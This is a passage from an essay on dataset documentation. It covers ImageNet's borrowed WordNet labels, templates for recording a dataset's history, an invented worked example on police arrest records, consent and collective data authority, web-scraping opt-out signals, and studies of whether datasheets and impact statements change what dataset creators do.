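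ImageNet's creators openly said that they had taken the categories from WordNet. A datasheet would have recorded the same source, so asking only about provenance would not have exposed the problem. They also needed to consider what WordNet was for. A dictionary should include insults, because people use them and other people look them up, but a list of labels for strangers' faces has a different purpose. Reading all 2,832 categories of people with this difference in mind would have taken about four hours, at five seconds each.

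The use of search engines is harder to put right, because ImageNet's creators had no impartial search engine to switch to. Hanna and colleagues cite research by Safiya Noble, who found that search engines associated words such as "professor" with white men. A history prompt could still have led ImageNet's creators to report who had ranked the pictures and for what audience. They did not specify which engines they used, so nobody can now reconstruct this part of the selection from their account.

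ImageNet's creators might also have answered "WordNet is a standard resource" and carried on. That would have been true, and it is the kind of disciplinary habit that Bourdieu thought people stop noticing. In 2019, ten years after ImageNet appeared, Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen examined its labels for people. They also built a website that labelled visitors' photographs using a program trained on ImageNet data, and it labelled one journalist with an ethnic slur.

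ImageNet's creators later removed all but 158 of its categories of people. Luccioni and Crawford examined 65 published models trained on some version of ImageNet. Only one used the cleaned version, although 20 dated from after its release. Another 24 used the 2011 version, which the official website no longer offers. The damage is limited because the smaller set that researchers used for ImageNet's competition has only three categories of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. But a correction after release does not change the copies people have already made, so creators need to ask where their categories came from before they publish.

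ImageNet's creators could not have supplied some of its history. Denton and colleagues had proposed studying the citation patterns and institutional networks around influential datasets, which hardly exist when a dataset is new. Hanna, Amironesei and Nicole (2021), in *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets*, analysed the major texts about ImageNet's creation and impact. They found that large computer-vision datasets rest on assumptions about accumulating ever more data, constructing meaning by computation, and keeping some kinds of data labour out of sight. Because these conclusions concern a whole field over many years, dataset creators can't supply them when they answer documentation prompts, though their answers can preserve material for later historians.

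### Templates with questions about the past

Some templates already cover parts of this history. Mrinalini Luthra and Maria Eskevich introduced the *data-envelope* in 2024 for cultural heritage datasets, such as digitised letters and registers. *Data-envelopes concept*, a guide from the Dutch humanities institute KNAW HuC, lists the template's current fields in five levels: identification, basic metadata, the data themselves, uses, and the human perspectives that may have influenced the dataset.

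The data level includes an entry for each source the creators reused, with its year of publication, its language, the period and places it covers, and any datasheet or data-envelope it already has. The creators also describe the selection criteria and the "digitisation pipeline", the steps from paper to file. These fields suit heritage collections, which have usually been through several rounds of selection, as clerks decided what to write, archivists what to keep, and libraries what to scan.

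The data-envelope is stronger on provenance than on past treatment. For example, someone documenting a trading company's register of enslaved people could complete every field about sources without mentioning that the company's clerks recorded each person's price but not the name that person's family used. They could put this under "known biases", but only if they thought of it as a bias. The vocabularies field would let them state which terms they used without explaining where the terms came from.

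*Artsheets for Datasets* adapts the datasheet to art. *From Reflection to Repair*, a review of 59 publications on dataset documentation (Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres et al., 2026), reports that it concentrates on the social, legal, cultural, historical and environmental factors specific to art datasets and gives fuller guidance than general templates. Art datasets need this guidance because a single object can have several histories. A carved mask may have been made in one century, taken by a collector in another and photographed by a museum in a third.

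In a field guide for users rather than creators of datasets, Ciston asks users to consider who made and funded a dataset and how those people's aims compare with their own. Users are also asked to look for stereotypes and inequalities in the dataset's structure as well as its contents. Ciston recommends learning what power the categories have, consulting people outside the team, and abandoning the project if the categories are too harmful.

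Asking users these questions makes sense because they know the new purpose. ImageNet's trouble came from a mismatch between an old purpose and a new one, and nobody at WordNet could have described that mismatch in the 1980s. But users depend on what creators recorded. Ciston expects users to find many of the answers in a datasheet or research paper, but warns that not all datasets have datasheets.

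Comparing datasets can sometimes reveal choices about categories that would be hard to notice in a single dataset. Ciston describes a study by Wouter Van Rossem and Annalisa Pelizza of how European nations record migrants. Some nations used finer categories than others for education or marital status, and the researchers concluded that the differences reflected how each nation perceived the migrants.

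### Three questions about police records

Police records reflect where the data came from, the categories borrowed to organise it and how people were treated in the past. Ciston mentions software that police departments and courts used to identify likely future offenders from historical crime records. Journalists at ProPublica found its predictions grossly inaccurate and biased against Black people.

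Suppose a city publishes a dataset of drug arrests from 2008 to 2019, and a company wants to train a program on it to predict where drug crime will happen. The city, the figures and the answers below are invented.

| Question | Checkable facts | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| What event creates a record, and which similar events leave none? | An officer creates a record when arresting someone on a drug charge. Officers do not record informal warnings. The department removed arrests of minors before release. | The records show where officers made arrests. They are probably a poor guide to where people use or sell drugs. |
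| Who drew up the categories, for what purpose, and when did they change? | The race field comes from the department's 1996 arrest form, and officers fill it in by sight. A "Hispanic" box first appears on the 2011 form. The share of people recorded as White fell from 58% in 2010 to 41% in 2012. | Officers probably recorded many Hispanic people as White before 2011, so comparisons across that year are unreliable. |
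| Has a court, inquiry or official review criticised how the department treated people in these records, and which records does this affect? | From 2009 to 2013 the department sent extra patrols to two districts. A court ruled in 2013 that officers there had stopped people without grounds. The districts have 12% of the city's residents and 31% of the arrests. | Some of these people would not have faced arrest for the same conduct elsewhere. The police union disputes this and says the patrols followed emergency calls. |

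Arrests per resident were about 3.3 times as high in the two districts as in the rest of the city. A program trained on these arrest records would predict more drug crime there, the police would send more officers, and the resulting arrests would seem to confirm the prediction. Adding more arrest records would make this worse. With these answers, the company could leave out records from the years of extra patrols, look for a measure that does not depend on patrols, or decide not to build the program.

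The middle column contains information that anyone could look up in an old form, a court ruling or the dataset itself. The right-hand column contains inferences, and a reader who disagrees with one can see what it is based on. For example, a reader who suspects that the White share fell because the population changed could compare that share with the census.

The division isn't exact, because choosing which facts to include involves interpretation. A creator could cite the ruling and omit the emergency calls without writing anything false. The question about courts also shares a problem with the campus assault figures. A department that nobody has investigated can truthfully report no criticism, so it may look better than one that opened its files to an inquiry. A creator who finds no criticism should therefore say where she looked.

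### How far back to go, and who should do it

A conscientious dataset creator might never finish tracing the history behind the data, because the arrest form leads to the drug laws and the laws lead to the politicians who passed them. One way to limit the work is to stop when a further answer would no longer change how anyone uses the data. The new box on the 2011 form affects which years a user can compare, whereas an old speech about drug laws probably changes nothing. But creators cannot foresee every use, so they would often have to guess which answers matter.

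A cruder rule is to go back one step, to the institution or list that supplied the records or categories, and explain what they were used for there. One step would have been enough to reach WordNet. If the supplier has its own documentation, the creator can link to it, as the data-envelope's field for each source allows. A company that borrowed its labels from ImageNet would then have to describe only ImageNet. The rule fails when the supplier has documented nothing, though the creator could at least say so.

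Critics also object that engineers have no training for this. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues raise the same concern about templates in general, noting that many practitioners have technical backgrounds and little training in ethics, yet the templates require them to judge social consequences in settings they may not understand. The templates are also designed as if records controlled by institutions were easy to get. Filling in the police table would take a records request, a search of court rulings and some skill at reading old forms. A journalist or librarian could do this, but a software team might well put it off until just before release and then write "not applicable".

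Jo and Gebru want to hire full-time data collectors who follow a professional code, as archivists do. In many organisations, archivists who break the code can lose their professional membership. A large company could easily afford such staff, but most doctoral students could not. Libraries have dealt with similar inequalities by forming consortia to share costs, though critics complained that these created bureaucracy and new imbalances of power among members. Technology companies may also be unwilling to share the datasets they profit from. For small teams, it seems more realistic to keep the factual part of each question short and let them write "we did not investigate this" without embarrassment.

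Historians disagree, but more often about why a police department concentrated on two districts than about whether it did, so separating facts from interpretation removes part of the difficulty. Where a dispute remains, a dataset's creator can report it and say who holds each view, as the table does with the police union. She shouldn't treat every view as equally well supported, since the findings of a court that heard evidence deserve more weight than a press release. A company with a product to sell will be tempted to choose the history that suits it, and a prompt that covers known disputes makes this a little harder to do unnoticed.

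### General and specialised templates

The police questions would need rewriting for a collection of paintings, and most of them would be pointless for a dataset of birdsong. Yet general-purpose tools are the norm. Of the 51 documentation tools that Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues classified, 29 were datasheets or frameworks, the most open-ended kinds. The review found that their designers often recognised that one tool does not suit every dataset, but left users to adapt it.

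Specialised templates answer this objection well. Designers have adapted the datasheet for healthcare, energy and art, and Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues found that the narrower tools gave clearer guidance on their use and met particular needs, such as a field's own terminology. A template for police data could also help a team without a historian by naming the documents to look for, because "list every version of the arrest form" is much easier to follow than "describe the historical context".

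However, specialisation makes datasets harder to compare. The Data Cards paper describes this as an unsolved problem with adapting its template. If one set of face photographs comes from a museum and has an Artsheet, and another comes from a hospital and has a healthcare datasheet, someone choosing between them may find no question that both teams answered. Research on whole fields would also be harder. Scheuerman and colleagues could count the papers that mentioned annotators' pay because they looked for the same facts in every paper.

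A specialised template can also narrow what people think to ask. If police departments designed the template for police data, they might leave out the question about court rulings. Specialists need to include people who appear in the records, but designers of documentation tools have seldom done this. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues found that 30 of the 51 proposals did not mention involving the people a tool would affect, and only two described both collecting those people's views and using them in the design.

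A short common core with specialised additions is probably the best arrangement. The data-envelope has a similar structure: its basic metadata follow DCAT, a standard for data catalogues, so a catalogue can list a heritage dataset beside any other, and later levels give the fuller description. For history, the core could cover who supplied the records and categories, what they used them for, and when the definitions changed, since these questions apply to census forms, WordNet and arrest records alike. Questions about past treatment would go in the specialised additions, where a police template could link to court rulings and a museum template to acquisition records. Users could no longer quickly compare datasets on past treatment, but there is no common scale for comparing a police force's unlawful stops with a museum's looted masks.

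## Consent: from a yes-or-no answer to the conditions of agreement

The parents of the children in CAFE, the collection of expressive faces, gave explicit consent, so its creators could answer yes to the datasheet's main question about consent. *Datasheets for Datasets* also includes prompts about any way to revoke consent "in the future or for certain uses" and about the dataset's likely impact on the people in it.

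A team can answer all of these prompts and still not tell readers whether anyone could have refused without losing something, or whether people understood how others might use the data later. Withdrawal might not work in practice, and the team might have asked the wrong people.

### What a yes leaves out

People who badly need money may not feel free to refuse. *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* (Andrews, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) mentions an attempt to reduce racial bias in a dataset by recruiting homeless people of colour. A datasheet could record their consent and payment without showing how little choice they had. A more informative prompt would be to ask what a person would have lost by saying no.

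Understanding later uses is harder still. Andrews and colleagues describe researchers who obtained informed consent and then trained a program to tell Uyghur, Korean and Tibetan faces apart. Critics objected because such a program could help the Chinese state watch Uyghurs, and it is unclear whether the participants knew this. Dataset creators often don't know about later uses either. For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 people who had built datasets with fairness in mind and found that they had no good way to track who used their data. These creators could count citations, but a paper may cite a dataset without using it.

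People can't withdraw from a dataset if they don't know they are in it. The creators of FFHQ, a set of faces collected from the web without consent, let people opt out, but Andrews and colleagues call this hollow because few people would know to do it. Scheuerman, Weathington and colleagues (2023), in *From Human to Data to Dataset*, examined 125 computer-vision datasets built from public sources and found that people can hardly trace their own images. They imagine Jordan, an events photographer whose wedding pictures end up in several datasets. Years later, some of the datasets have disappeared, but copies and trained models remain. One search tool covers six datasets that used the photo-sharing site Flickr, but it works by matching usernames, so it could help Jordan but not the wedding guests.

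Permission can also come from the wrong person. Jordan may have published the pictures of the guests under a Creative Commons licence, which lets others reuse them. The licence covers the photographer's copyright, but the guests never agreed to anything. A parent may also agree on behalf of a child who would rather not take part.

### Legal permission, personal consent and collective authority

A dataset creator may have a legal right to use data without the agreement of the people it describes. European data-protection law recognises grounds other than consent. European copyright law also lets anyone mine text and data they can lawfully access, unless the rightholder has opted out in a machine-readable form. In the United States, university ethics boards typically don't review research on public data. A template should therefore have separate fields for whether the creator complied with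 the law and whether the people described agreed.

In research ethics, informed consent requires that people have enough information to decide, understand that information, and be free of pressure. All three conditions concern an individual, so they don't suit data that in some sense belong to a group very well. For example, a speaker can agree to have her voice recorded, but she can't decide alone what companies may do with her language.

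The CARE principles address this kind of authority. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance developed them, and according to the University of Auckland's *CARE principles for Indigenous data*, Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori Data Sovereignty Network, was involved. The University of Cambridge's *CARE principles* presents them as a complement to the FAIR principles for making data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The right-hand column below gives a possible documentation prompt for each CARE principle.

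| Principle | Meaning | Possible prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Collective benefit | Indigenous peoples can benefit from the data | What does the community gain, and who agreed that this was enough? |
| Authority to control | Others respect Indigenous peoples' authority over the data | Which body can refuse a new use? |
| Responsibility | People who work with the data share how it supports self-determination and collective benefit | How do users report back, and to whom? |
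| Ethics | Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing come first at every stage | Who in the community assessed possible harms, and when? |

A corpus of spoken Māori shows why these prompts matter. *Power to the People?* recounts that the Māori community recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech over ten days in 2018, enough to build speech recognition and grammar tools. The community then had to take explicit steps to keep companies from obtaining the recordings. It insists that any technology built with the recordings must directly and primarily benefit Māori people, and that Māori people should build it. A datasheet that recorded only the speakers' consent would omit these conditions, which are what a company most needs to know.

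Collective authority can also conflict with state law. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024) explains that for Māori, data sovereignty means holding anyone who uses Māori data to Māori standards and laws rather than those of the colonial government. *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* (2026) defines Māori research data broadly, including data about Māori knowledge, resources and environments as well as people.

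An outsider may not know which body to ask for consent, and members of a community may disagree about who speaks for it. A dataset creator should at least name the body she asked and explain why she chose it. A group's consent should not override an individual's refusal, and a speaker should be able to have her voice removed without the group's approval.

### Recommendations for images of people

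Andrews and colleagues at Sony AI wrote recommendations for datasets that test whether computer-vision programs work fairly and reliably on people. They want creators to write a *purpose statement* before collecting any data, explaining why they need it, what it should contain, who will use it and which uses they permit. They worry that creators can fit ordinary documentation to whatever data they ended up with. With a purpose statement, readers can compare the finished dataset with the original plan and more easily notice when creators start using the data in ways nobody agreed to.

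Other researchers could review the statement in advance. More than 300 journals already accept "registered reports", in which reviewers judge a study's plan before its results exist. Early acceptance would also make it less risky to spend money on a carefully collected dataset.

On consent, the main recommendations are:

- Get explicit consent, in plain language, from everyone who appears in an image or whom a viewer could identify from it.
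- For children and others who cannot fully protect themselves, get a guardian's consent and the person's own assent. If the person refuses, the guardian's wishes don't matter.
- Judge vulnerability by circumstances, such as whether the person asking has authority over the person who answers.
- Provide a simple way to withdraw, including one that works offline.
- Record each person's country of residence, which determines the rights they have.
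- Remove the whole body and clothing of anyone who did not consent, because programs can sometimes recognise people whose faces someone has blurred.

Large projects could let participants approve or refuse each new use through a website. A board of participants could instead decide for everyone, which is closer to collective authority.

Some of these recommendations conflict. To delete someone's pictures on request, a creator needs a record linking that person to the pictures, and that record could leak. The recommendations could also be expensive to follow. Andrews and colleagues cite a dataset of 62,000 crowdsourced pictures of objects that cost $1.08 per image, even though it included no identifiable people whose consent was needed. At that price, a collection of 12.8 billion images would cost nearly $14 billion. They concede that their recommendations may not scale to that size, but argue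 that very large datasets have caused many of the problems they want to prevent. They drew on about 500 studies and online resources, but did not test whether participants who go through these procedures understand more or feel freer to refuse.

### The work of asking

The World Wide Dishes team found that consent depended on a lot of work that a datasheet would not record. *The Human Labour of Data Work* describes how the project gathered information on 765 dishes associated with 106 countries, mostly through a month-long campaign in April 2024. Its organisers relied on "community ambassadors", people with close ties to a region who recruited contributors, explained the project and passed on complaints.

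During testing, the ambassadors warned that contributors could read the consent form but not understand it. A university ethics committee had approved the text, and people could translate it into their own languages, but terms such as "cookies" meant little to some of them. The organisers and ambassadors wrote a short version covering the project's purpose, procedures and privacy, with a link to the full form. A datasheet that reproduced the original wording would have looked complete without revealing this problem, so creators could usefully report how they checked that people understood the form and what they changed afterwards.

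Trust took longer to build. Social media posts brought in fewer contributions than one ambassador had hoped, so she wrote to people individually. Another ambassador had organised free AI classes in Lagos for more than six years and thought this reassured people that nobody was taking advantage of them. Contributors asked for WhatsApp groups instead of mailing lists, and the organisers agreed, although this meant using their personal accounts for work.

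But the relationships that helped people understand the project may also have made it harder to refuse, since a request from a cousin or a teacher is harder to ignore than one from a mailing list. The project had no money to pay contributors, and some ambassadors limited whom they approached because they were asking friends and relatives to work for free. Ambassadors also encouraged people to contribute by showing them how poorly existing AI systems represented their food. The organisers later worried about presenting the choice as "participate or be excluded", since better data alone would not undo the discrimination behind this poor representation.

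Many contributors also phoned their mothers or grandmothers to ask how to make a dish. The consent page was for the person submitting the entry, so the relatives' agreement presumably depended on what the contributor told them. This may be harmless for a recipe, but it would be more troubling for a family's medical history.

The evidence comes mainly from nine organisers who had also served as ambassadors. They could describe their own work well but were less able to judge whether contributors felt free to refuse. A datasheet could at least state who invited people to take part and how they knew them.

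### Data scraped from the web

None of this is possible when a program collects billions of web pages. The dataset's creators never meet the people in the data, and nobody reads more than a tiny part of it. Web-scale collection is an obstacle to reflexive documentation in general, because a team can't discuss a label with someone it can't find, or examine choices about individual items when nobody made any.

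Some dataset creators avoid indiscriminate scraping. One of the people Zhao and colleagues interviewed spent two years downloading material by hand because the source did not allow scraping. But another interviewee doubted that developers would train on fair datasets unless the datasets were very large.

A team that scrapes the web still chooses its sources and decides which refusals to respect. A consent prompt can require the team to report those choices, the groups they are likely to affect, and its reasons for going ahead.

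Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, audited CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion pairs of image links and captions. They examined the 50 web domains that supplied the most images in a small English-language part of it. About 60% of the images from these domains came from sites whose terms forbid scraping, although some sites may have changed their terms since the data was collected.

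For many images, the researchers couldn't check the relevant terms because CommonPool's creators had published the address of each image file but not of the page where it appeared. The file was often hosted on a storage company's server. Lee and colleagues recommend publishing the page address as well, which would not require contacting any photographers.

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to list the crawlers (programs that automatically fetch web pages) they don't want. Compliance is voluntary, and *terms.txt* (2026) points out that the file cannot distinguish AI training from search indexing or state a price. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 64.1% of the files it examined had only general rules for all crawlers, which reveal little about the owner's view of AI.

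*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) found that restrictions on AI crawlers spread quickly between April 2023 and April 2024, from almost none to more than 5% of the text in three training collections. For the most actively maintained sites, the share was over a quarter.

Some publishers now refuse every crawler they have not approved. *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) reports that Dow Jones adopted this policy in May 2026 for its consumer news sites, including the *Journal*. About 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers do the same. The *Journal* still admits more than 60 crawlers, including three from OpenAI, which has a licensing deal with the *Journal*'s parent company worth over $250 million. For such publishers, refusing crawlers is partly a way to start negotiating the terms of access.

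Elsewhere, the site owner may not have made any decision. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million sites in five European countries in October 2026. The share of sites that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Most of the Czech opt-outs came from one online-shop platform that forbids training unless a shop owner changes the setting. Without that platform's opt-outs, the Czech rate would have been 0.84%.

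Opt-outs covered 60% to 95% of a platform's sites when the platform set them by default, but at most 2.1% when owners had to switch them on. Lawenda calls this "delegated consent". An opt-out may therefore not be the owner's choice, and the absence of one isn't evidence that the owner agrees. A dataset's creator should still respect the signals, since a platform's default may well protect owners who would have objected, but shouldn't describe the owners of all the remaining sites as willing.

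Whether a dataset respects opt-outs also depends on when its contents are downloaded. CommonPool drew on Common Crawl, a web archive whose crawler obeys robots.txt, but Lee and colleagues found that many of the sites now block that crawler. They suspect that the owners objected after the archive had copied their pages. Because CommonPool contains links to images, each user must download the images again, and the download software does not identify itself as an AI crawler by default. A statement that opt-outs were respected could therefore be accurate for the original collection but not for any later download.

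Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support a simpler signal, a single entry in robots.txt that allows or forbids training. The body that sets internet standards has not approved it. Critics object that the proposal treats training as permitted unless a site opts out, and that the companies haven't promised not to buy material from other scrapers. Dataset creators should therefore state which signals they checked, when they checked them, and whether their suppliers did too.

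The people in a newspaper's stories cannot block a crawler, even though the newspaper can. Dataset creators could name the groups likely to be affected, such as patients on health forums or children on family blogs, without identifying anyone. They should also consider who is left out when they respect opt-outs. In Lawenda's data, popular sites opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as others, so respecting opt-outs changes what kind of writing remains.

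Sometimes there is a good reason not to seek consent. If Waseem and Hovy had needed permission for each tweet in their hate-speech dataset, people who post abuse could have kept their tweets out of the research. Scheuerman and colleagues also note that researchers use scraping to audit websites, and that banning it could give the sites too much power. But these arguments support particular projects, and a company that wants more photographs for a commercial product would need a different argument.

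### Recording a failure

Critics can fairly object that such answers only record a failure that documentation cannot fix. A creator who writes "we asked nobody, and nobody can withdraw" is honest, but the wedding guest is still in the dataset. A carefully completed form might even make the collection look more respectable than it is. Lee and colleagues warn that people who download an open dataset may already assume its creators have dealt with consent.

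People can contest a reason once it is recorded. The answer "Not applicable, public data" gives critics little to challenge. A creator could instead write, "We kept sites that forbid scraping because removing them would have eliminated over half the images, and we did not try a smaller set." Another team could then try the smaller set, a site owner could complain, and a company choosing between datasets could pick one that excludes those sites.

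This works only if somebody reads the reason and has the power to act on it. The wedding guest probably won't, so she depends on journalists, researchers or reviewers to object for her. They can do the most before collection, when a reviewer who isn't convinced by the reason in a purpose statement can still ask for a different plan. After release, old copies stay in use, as they did with ImageNet. People had downloaded CommonPool more than two million times by July 2025.

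## Whether the questions change what creators do

Supporters of documentation also hope the questions will improve datasets before anyone reads the answers, by making creators think.

The hope that these questions change what creators do covers four different outcomes. For example, someone on a team that sorts photographs of children into five racial groups may notice that it has no category for a child whose parents come from two of them. The team may write about the problem in the documentation. It may change the dataset by adding a category or dropping the list. That change may reduce harm, if a program trained on the photographs misreads fewer children. Any of these can happen without the next, and a team can fix its categories without writing about them. The best evidence is about noticing problems, and it comes from people who read documentation rather than people who write it.

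### Engineers with and without a datasheet

In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) gave 23 machine-learning engineers a task with several flaws. A chain of jewellery shops wanted a program that would find faces in its security footage, and later one that would recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. The engineers received 171 photographs of faces as sample training data. About 71% seemed to show men and 89% white people. Boyd had created this imbalance on purpose, and it would probably make the program less accurate for everyone else.

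She randomly picked eleven engineers to receive a datasheet too. Everyone then had about 25 minutes to explore the material and plan what to do, thinking aloud while she recorded their voices and screens. She published the study in 2021.

Seven of the eleven engineers with a datasheet raised an ethical issue before anyone asked them a question, compared with four of the twelve without one. If the datasheet made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about 15% of the time. Boyd also classified the remarks herself, from recordings that showed who had a datasheet. The numbers alone are therefore weak evidence, but the recordings support them. Ten of the eleven opened the datasheet unprompted, and four raised their first issue while reading it. One engineer went through it remarking cheerfully that most of the answers didn't matter for the task, then reached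 a question about whether anyone had analysed the dataset's impact on the people in it, saw that the answer was no, and said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable".

Engineers raised six issues in response to the datasheet, three of them prompted by technical answers, such as how the creators had selected the photographs. A factual question can evidently prompt someone to think about ethics, as Bender and Friedman had expected of their data statement.

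A simpler prompt worked better. At the end of each session, Boyd asked directly about ethical or legal issues, and by then 22 of the 23 engineers had named at least one. The exception was the engineer who had a datasheet and never opened it. Most of them could see a problem but may not have thought it was part of the task. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, which may have made both groups think more about race and policing. Boyd warns that repeating a question in the same form may lead to a habitual "no", and suggests asking at irregular intervals. A documentation template has fixed questions, so creators who fill in many templates could easily develop this habit.

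The experiment tested readers of a datasheet that Boyd had filled in herself. She disclosed that the photographs came from a mostly white and male website and that the people in them might not have consented. A creator with a dataset to promote may be less frank. The study therefore shows how a candid datasheet can help the next user, but not whether writing one would have led the creator to collect different photographs.

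### Creators who fill in the form

The closest study of documentation authors, from 2022, is less encouraging. For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, Heger, Marquis and colleagues sent the datasheet's questions, then 51, to 14 practitioners at one large technology company. They asked each practitioner to answer for a dataset they had recently worked with, and interviewed them before and after. Two of the five researchers had helped write *Datasheets for Datasets*, so those two had little reason to want a bad result.

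The practitioners thought documentation was useful because it would preserve knowledge when a colleague left, help newcomers and keep people out of legal trouble. But they did not connect the questions with preventing harm until the interviewer prompted them, in some cases more than once. Even someone who had trained to be a team's contact for responsible AI listed other benefits first. Most of them wanted to learn from a document whether company policy allowed them to use a dataset, and the question of whether they should use it rarely came up.

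Only one of the eleven completed forms that Heger and colleagues analysed had consistently detailed answers. Five people answered the question about unsuitable uses with some version of "no". One objected to another question about future harms because they "cannot predict the future". People who did not know an answer often left it blank, and only one person asked a colleague for help. Those who worked with data from another team often could not say how it was collected, and trusted that the other team had done it properly. They would have had at least as much trouble with questions about who had power over whom.

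Some participants said that the exercise made them think, and one began to consider other datasets while filling in the form. Gebru and colleagues hoped for this effect. However, the participants reported it themselves, and the study did not track whether anyone later changed the datasets.

The conditions were also unfavourable. The form was a 15-page Word document about data that already existed, and it left out the advice to read the questions before collecting anything. Ten of the fourteen chose datasets that grow continuously, which the datasheet was not designed for. Only two were preparing a dataset for people outside the company. Heger and colleagues insist that their study is not an evaluation of datasheets, and it would be unfair to read it as one. It is better evidence of what happens when a company simply emails its staff a long form, which is probably how many companies would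 do it.

Their main suggestion is to explain the purpose of each question where it matters. A creator who reports that a dataset identifies racial groups could then see a prompt about the assumptions behind those groups. One who reports what data workers earned could see a prompt about the client's power over them. Creators would then see the concerns of Miceli and colleagues while thinking about a concrete case. Those to whom a prompt didn't apply wouldn't see it, which would help because most participants already thought the form was too long.

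### A year of compulsory statements

The practitioners were not required to take the form seriously. The closest thing to a trial of compulsory reflection came in 2020, when NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required every paper to include a statement about its possible good and bad effects on society. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers for *AI Ethics Statements*.

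The average impact statement had 169 words. The shortest was "Not applicable", and the longest, in the paper that introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3, had 4,337 words. About 10% of papers effectively had no discussion of their impact, which the conference allowed for very theoretical work, but 75% of theory papers included some attempt at one.

Authors wrote more about benefits than about harms. On average, a statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", and 1.3 synonyms of "strength" and 0.6 of "limitation". Counting words is crude, since an author who promises to reduce a harm uses a negative word to describe a benefit, but a closer reading supports the result. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) analysed 300 of the statements and found some that mentioned only benefits.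 In others, authors named a broad field of application without explaining what would change in it, or wrote that everything depended on how people used the method. Some statements were careful, including one that discussed parole decisions in detail.

Authors had reasons to be brief. The conference said in its guidance that it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but its call for papers warned that it might reject papers on ethical grounds. An author could reasonably wonder whether a frank statement would hurt the paper's chances. Nanayakkara and colleagues also cite a small survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers that year. Respondents described the statement as a burden and wanted examples to follow, and most had spent less than two hours on it.

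A requirement can produce a lot of writing, some of it thoughtful, but it is much harder to tell whether the requirement prompted the thought. Papers on the social aspects of machine learning had an opt-out rate of 1%, compared with 25% for theory, and their statements were nearly twice as long. Perhaps these authors had more to discuss, or perhaps they had thought about social effects for years and would have done so without the rule. There was no comparison group of similar authors without the requirement. Most people presumably also wrote the statement after finishing the research, when it could affect only their next project.

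The comparison with dataset documentation is also loose, because authors classed only 12 of the 1,898 papers mainly under "data, challenges, implementations and software". Dataset creators answer more specific questions than "what might this do to society?" and may find them easier. The conference replaced the separate statement with a checklist in 2021.

Olteanu and colleagues, who want such statements in responsible-AI papers too, suggest separating the search for possible harms from the search for remedies, which template designers could also do. Otherwise, authors may concentrate on problems they know how to fix. Olteanu and colleagues also warn that too many requirements may stop people from engaging seriously with any of them, and call the statements "not a panacea".

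### From noticing to changing

Some creators recognize a problem in their dataset and describe it well, but don't fix it. Zhao and colleagues interviewed 30 people who had built datasets with fairness in mind, and many of them had done this. Two pointed out that medical data usually includes only two genders, which erases many identities. Another had created regional categories, including one for Asia, despite knowing how much each region varied. Participants used categories they considered inadequate because they lacked the data or time for finer ones, or because people in their discipline expected the usual ones.

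One participant thought that settling labels by majority vote would "squash or stifle diverse opinions" on subjective tasks. A creator who preserves annotators' disagreement for this reason may find it harder to publish, because reviewers of dataset papers may ask how well annotators agreed and treat low agreement as a sign of bad data.

Zhao and colleagues recruited people who already cared about fairness, which makes their participants unusual. For these participants, a reflexive question would mostly have confirmed what they already knew, though their answers could still help users and might support a request to a manager for more money. The questions seem most likely to change a dataset when its creator has missed the problem and is free to fix it. That may be true of a lone researcher who is still choosing her categories, but it usually isn't true of a contractor working from a client's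 list.

Boyd's study offers a little evidence that a datasheet can change engineers' plans. The four engineers who considered replacing the photographs with another dataset all had the datasheet. But the project was imaginary, so none of them had to find the money for new photographs. Some of the other remedies were worse than doing nothing. Two engineers considered editing photographs of white people to darken their skin, and one of them dropped the idea on realising that facial features differ too. Noticing an imbalance also did not settle what a balanced dataset would look like. Some engineers wanted equal groups, while others wanted the groups to match the shops' customers, the American population or, in one case, the population of criminals.

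Even a sensible change to a dataset may not reduce harm, because people can keep using old copies, as they did with ImageNet. To show a reduction in harm, researchers would have to follow a dataset into the products built on it and compare the results with what would have happened without the change, which none of these studies did.

### Fifty-one tools

People have kept designing documentation tools despite the shortage of evidence. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues searched research databases, conference proceedings and the open web in early 2025 and reviewed 59 publications on dataset documentation. Eight studied existing tools, and the other 51 each proposed or extended one. Thirty-one of those tools date from 2022 to 2024.

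The designers disagree about what documentation is for. Some, including Gebru and colleagues, see it as a chance for creators to reflect. Others want to help users scrutinise a dataset quickly. The Dataset Nutrition Label, for example, gives users statistics and facts about a dataset's origin so they can discard a bad one before building on it. A third group wants to help organisations put their data in order when files are scattered across several systems and nobody is sure which version is current. One of this group's tools sorts datasets in the background by their metadata (the descriptive information attached to a file).

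Making datasets easy to find can conflict with encouraging their creators to reflect. A short, machine-readable record suits someone searching thousands of datasets, but it leaves creators little room to explain their doubts. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues describe a compact version of the datasheet that left out the original's reflective questions without discussing the consequences. Anyone who judged that version by how quickly people could find a dataset would consider it an improvement.

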